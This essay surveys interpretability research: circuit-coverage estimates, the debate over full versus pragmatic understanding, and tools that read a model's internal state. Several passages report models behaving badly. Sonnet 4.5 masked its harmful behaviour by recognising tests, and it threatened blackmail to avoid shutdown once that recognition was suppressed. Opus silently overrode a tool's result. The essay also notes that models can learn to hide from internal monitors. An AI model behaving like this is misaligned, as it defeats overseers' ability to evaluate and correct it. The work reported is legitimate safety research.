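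Suppose a model has a million circuits and researchers have mapped 1,000 of them. Their coverage by count is 0.1%. Their coverage by use is the mapped circuits' share of all the times the model uses any circuit, which depends on how unevenly it uses them. A simple assumption is that use is proportional to one over rank, so the model uses its most common circuit twice as often as the next one and 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. If the mapped circuits are the 1,000 most used, their share is

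(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 7.49 / 14.39 ≈ 52%

Nobody has measured how often a language model uses each of its circuits, so this is only an illustration. The nearest evidence is indirect. Measured feature frequencies fell roughly as 1/rank to 1/rank^1.2, and the loss curves of the Pythia models suggested 1/rank^1.083 for skills. The result changes a lot with the exponent:

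| How use falls with rank | Share of use covered by the top 1,000 | Circuits needed to cover 90% of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 0.1% | 900,000 |
| 1/rank^0.5 | 3% | 810,000 |
| 1/rank^0.8 | 21% | 609,000 |
| 1/rank | 52% | 237,000 |
| 1/rank^1.083 | 66% | 83,000 |
| 1/rank^1.2 | 82% | 7,300 |

The total number of circuits matters less. If the model had a billion circuits and each circuit's use were still proportional to one over its rank, the top 1,000 would account for 35% of all use.

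All these figures assume that researchers have mapped the most-used circuits, but they don't know how to identify them. A random 1,000 circuits would cover 0.1% of use on average. If the fifteen or so circuits mapped by hand were the most used, they would cover 23% of use, but one of them is the Dallas circuit, which the model uses on very few texts.

A map that covers half of all circuit uses can also explain far fewer than half of a model's predictions. If each prediction takes ten circuits, and each circuit independently has a 52% chance of being on the map, the map contains all ten for only about one prediction in 700. Circuits that work together are probably mapped together, so the real figure should be higher, but it could still be far below half.

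### Rare circuits and missing ones

Under the one-over-rank assumption, the least-used of the million circuits accounts for one use in 14 million, so mapping it adds almost nothing to coverage by use. But if the model uses one circuit per token, it will use this one about 70,000 times in a trillion tokens, which is enough to matter if the circuit does something harmful.

Rare circuits may matter more than common ones for safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that risks often arise in edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation that reduces a model to its main features leaves out those cases. So although mapping the most-used circuits first is a sensible way to explain how a model handles ordinary text, it may be a poor way to look for dangerous behavior.

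A partial map can show that a mechanism exists, but not that one is absent. Suppose researchers drew 1,000 circuits at random from the million, understood every one and found none harmful. They could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the circuits are harmful, but nearly 3,000 could still be. If they had instead chosen circuits that were easy to study, they couldn't draw even that conclusion.

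The same problem affects narrower questions. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues that a perfect answer to any question about a model requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates that answer. For example, researchers who have found the circuit behind a refusal would also have to rule out another circuit that overrides it in some situations.

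### The 2027 goal

Amodei is asking for less than a complete map. In his April 2025 essay, he described a "brain scan" for models, a checkup that would probably find a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bet on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, so the 2027 goal was either more modest than that scan or optimistic by his own forecast.

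His main argument is that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

It is hard to say what would count as detecting "most" problems, because nobody has a list of the flaws that arise by themselves. Researchers can count how many planted flaws a tool finds, but a tool could find nine in ten of those and still miss a whole class of natural ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also object to Amodei's comparison with MRI, since an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron. Their objection is an argument against relying on circuits, but a scan that used other methods could still meet the goal.

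As of late 2026, Anthropic has tools that find some real problems in its models. But its own researchers warn that these tools produce false information or could miss a harmful behavior, so reliable detection still seems out of reach.

### Whether to aim for full understanding

Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, argues that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing values here and there. Each value gives a little information, but the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer at once which assumptions were wrong. Complete understanding would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is well-behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

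He also expects future AI to be very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can think of. He sees this as a reason to work towards stricter tests step by step, starting with small models. Researchers who had a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

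The commenter who raised hidden structure doubts that this leads to full understanding. A person can't keep track of all the detail in a large model. Looking up only the relevant detail doesn't solve this, because something left out might change the answer. Researchers could settle for good but imperfect arguments, though backup parts and heads that push against the right answer make even those difficult. The commenter still wants this research to continue, partly because it is more likely to carry over to very different AI systems.

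Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of full understanding. Its leader, Neel Nanda, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the team's reasons. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how well they reconstructed a model's activity at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding the model. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't.

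Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a concrete safety problem and trying the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of harmful behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity that represented being tested, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't know which circuits were involved, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than this method.

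This is good evidence that a partial understanding can be useful, but if developers train a model to score well on some internal signal, the model may learn to hide what the signal measures. Another commenter on Gao's post argues that a full understanding would be harder to fool and would let developers correct the cause. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 blog post, adds that practical tests reward whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

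The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want work on it to stop. DeepMind and Gao mainly disagree about where an additional researcher would be most useful.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and recommend assuming that mechanistic interpretability will fail. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to remember. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such an explanation existed, a much smaller program could probably do the model's job.

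Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding which parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, it uses for one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or suppress, for example to make a model more honest.

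Their argument about size is convincing against a short explanation of the whole model, but it doesn't rule out one for a single behaviour. Researchers explained the core of the Dallas answer in a few steps and confirmed the explanation by experiment. A pattern across many neurons is also a simplification, so it might miss the same edge cases as a circuit. Their claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend after 2026, when Anthropic used interpretability to trace faults in its own models. But much of that work began with tools that don't map circuits, which fits their advice better than Gao's.

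### Reading a model's state without its circuits

Some of these tools translate a model's activity into ordinary language. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. It must be trained on examples with known answers, such as what the system prompt said. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), this limits the training data to things researchers already know how to check. Whether an oracle answers other questions correctly depends on how well it generalises.

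A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. One copy of the model reads a vector of activity and writes a description of it. A second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, and after training they recover 60–80% of the variance. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affects the result, so the copies don't seem to be using a hidden code.

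These descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the message gave any plausible hint. The researchers suspected faulty training data and, without mapping a circuit, traced the problem to examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

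In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they later outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The researchers had to map only one prompt to check this explanation.

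They needed to check it because the descriptions often contain invented details. One described a text as mentioning a particular Korean historical source when it was only about Korean historical records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several tokens are more likely to be true. But they could measure this only for claims about the text, because nobody can look up what a model was really thinking.

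These tools reduce the need for a full map when researchers are looking for problems. Researchers can read descriptions, form a hypothesis and map only the few prompts that would test it. The tools do little to show that a problem is absent, since each description covers one layer at one token and leaves out 20–40% of the variance there.

### A small workspace and a lot of automatic processing

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which suggests that some of a model's activity is much more important to read than the rest. They looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated

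J = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

over 1,000 texts. J estimates how a small change in the layer's activity would typically affect the model's final activity at that token and later ones. Applying J to a layer's activity, followed by the model's usual conversion into words, gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to say. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens and the activity that it picks out the J-space.

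In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 of these word directions are typically active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variance. But the model relies on them for reasoning. When it is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the J-space, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6.

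Gurnee and colleagues tested what the model can do without this activity by removing the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on multi-step questions dropped to near zero. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Most of its predictions on ordinary text also changed little.

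The J-space might therefore reveal a harmful plan that takes deliberate reasoning, even if nobody has mapped the circuits behind it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 discovers an executive's affair and could use it as blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model never blackmailed the executive, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. It may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

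Nanda is cautious about that last step. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he notes that suppressing a word can change what a model writes, and that text affects what it does next. He is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens can read part of it. His group reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, but the group's tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because that model is weaker or the experiments had mistakes.

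He also separates methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. The lens mostly finds variables. It can show that "spider" is active, but not how the model got from webs to spiders, which is what a circuit would explain. Nanda wants to use the lens in audits of Google's Gemini models, mainly to suggest hypotheses. He doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and he says practically no existing interpretability method does.

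The lens can miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line has. While it does this, no numbers appear in the J-space, and changing the word directions for numbers doesn't affect where the lines break. If someone asks for the number of characters, the count appears in the J-space, and changing it changes the answer.

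A harmful behaviour could work the way line breaking does. Gurnee and colleagues warn that if training reinforces the behaviour enough, it might become a fixed circuit that bypasses the J-space. The lens also works with single tokens, so it may miss a plan whose main idea has no one-token name. They therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Monitoring could make a map of deliberate reasoning less urgent, but ruling out a harmful habit would still require understanding the automatic processing, which makes up most of the model's activity.
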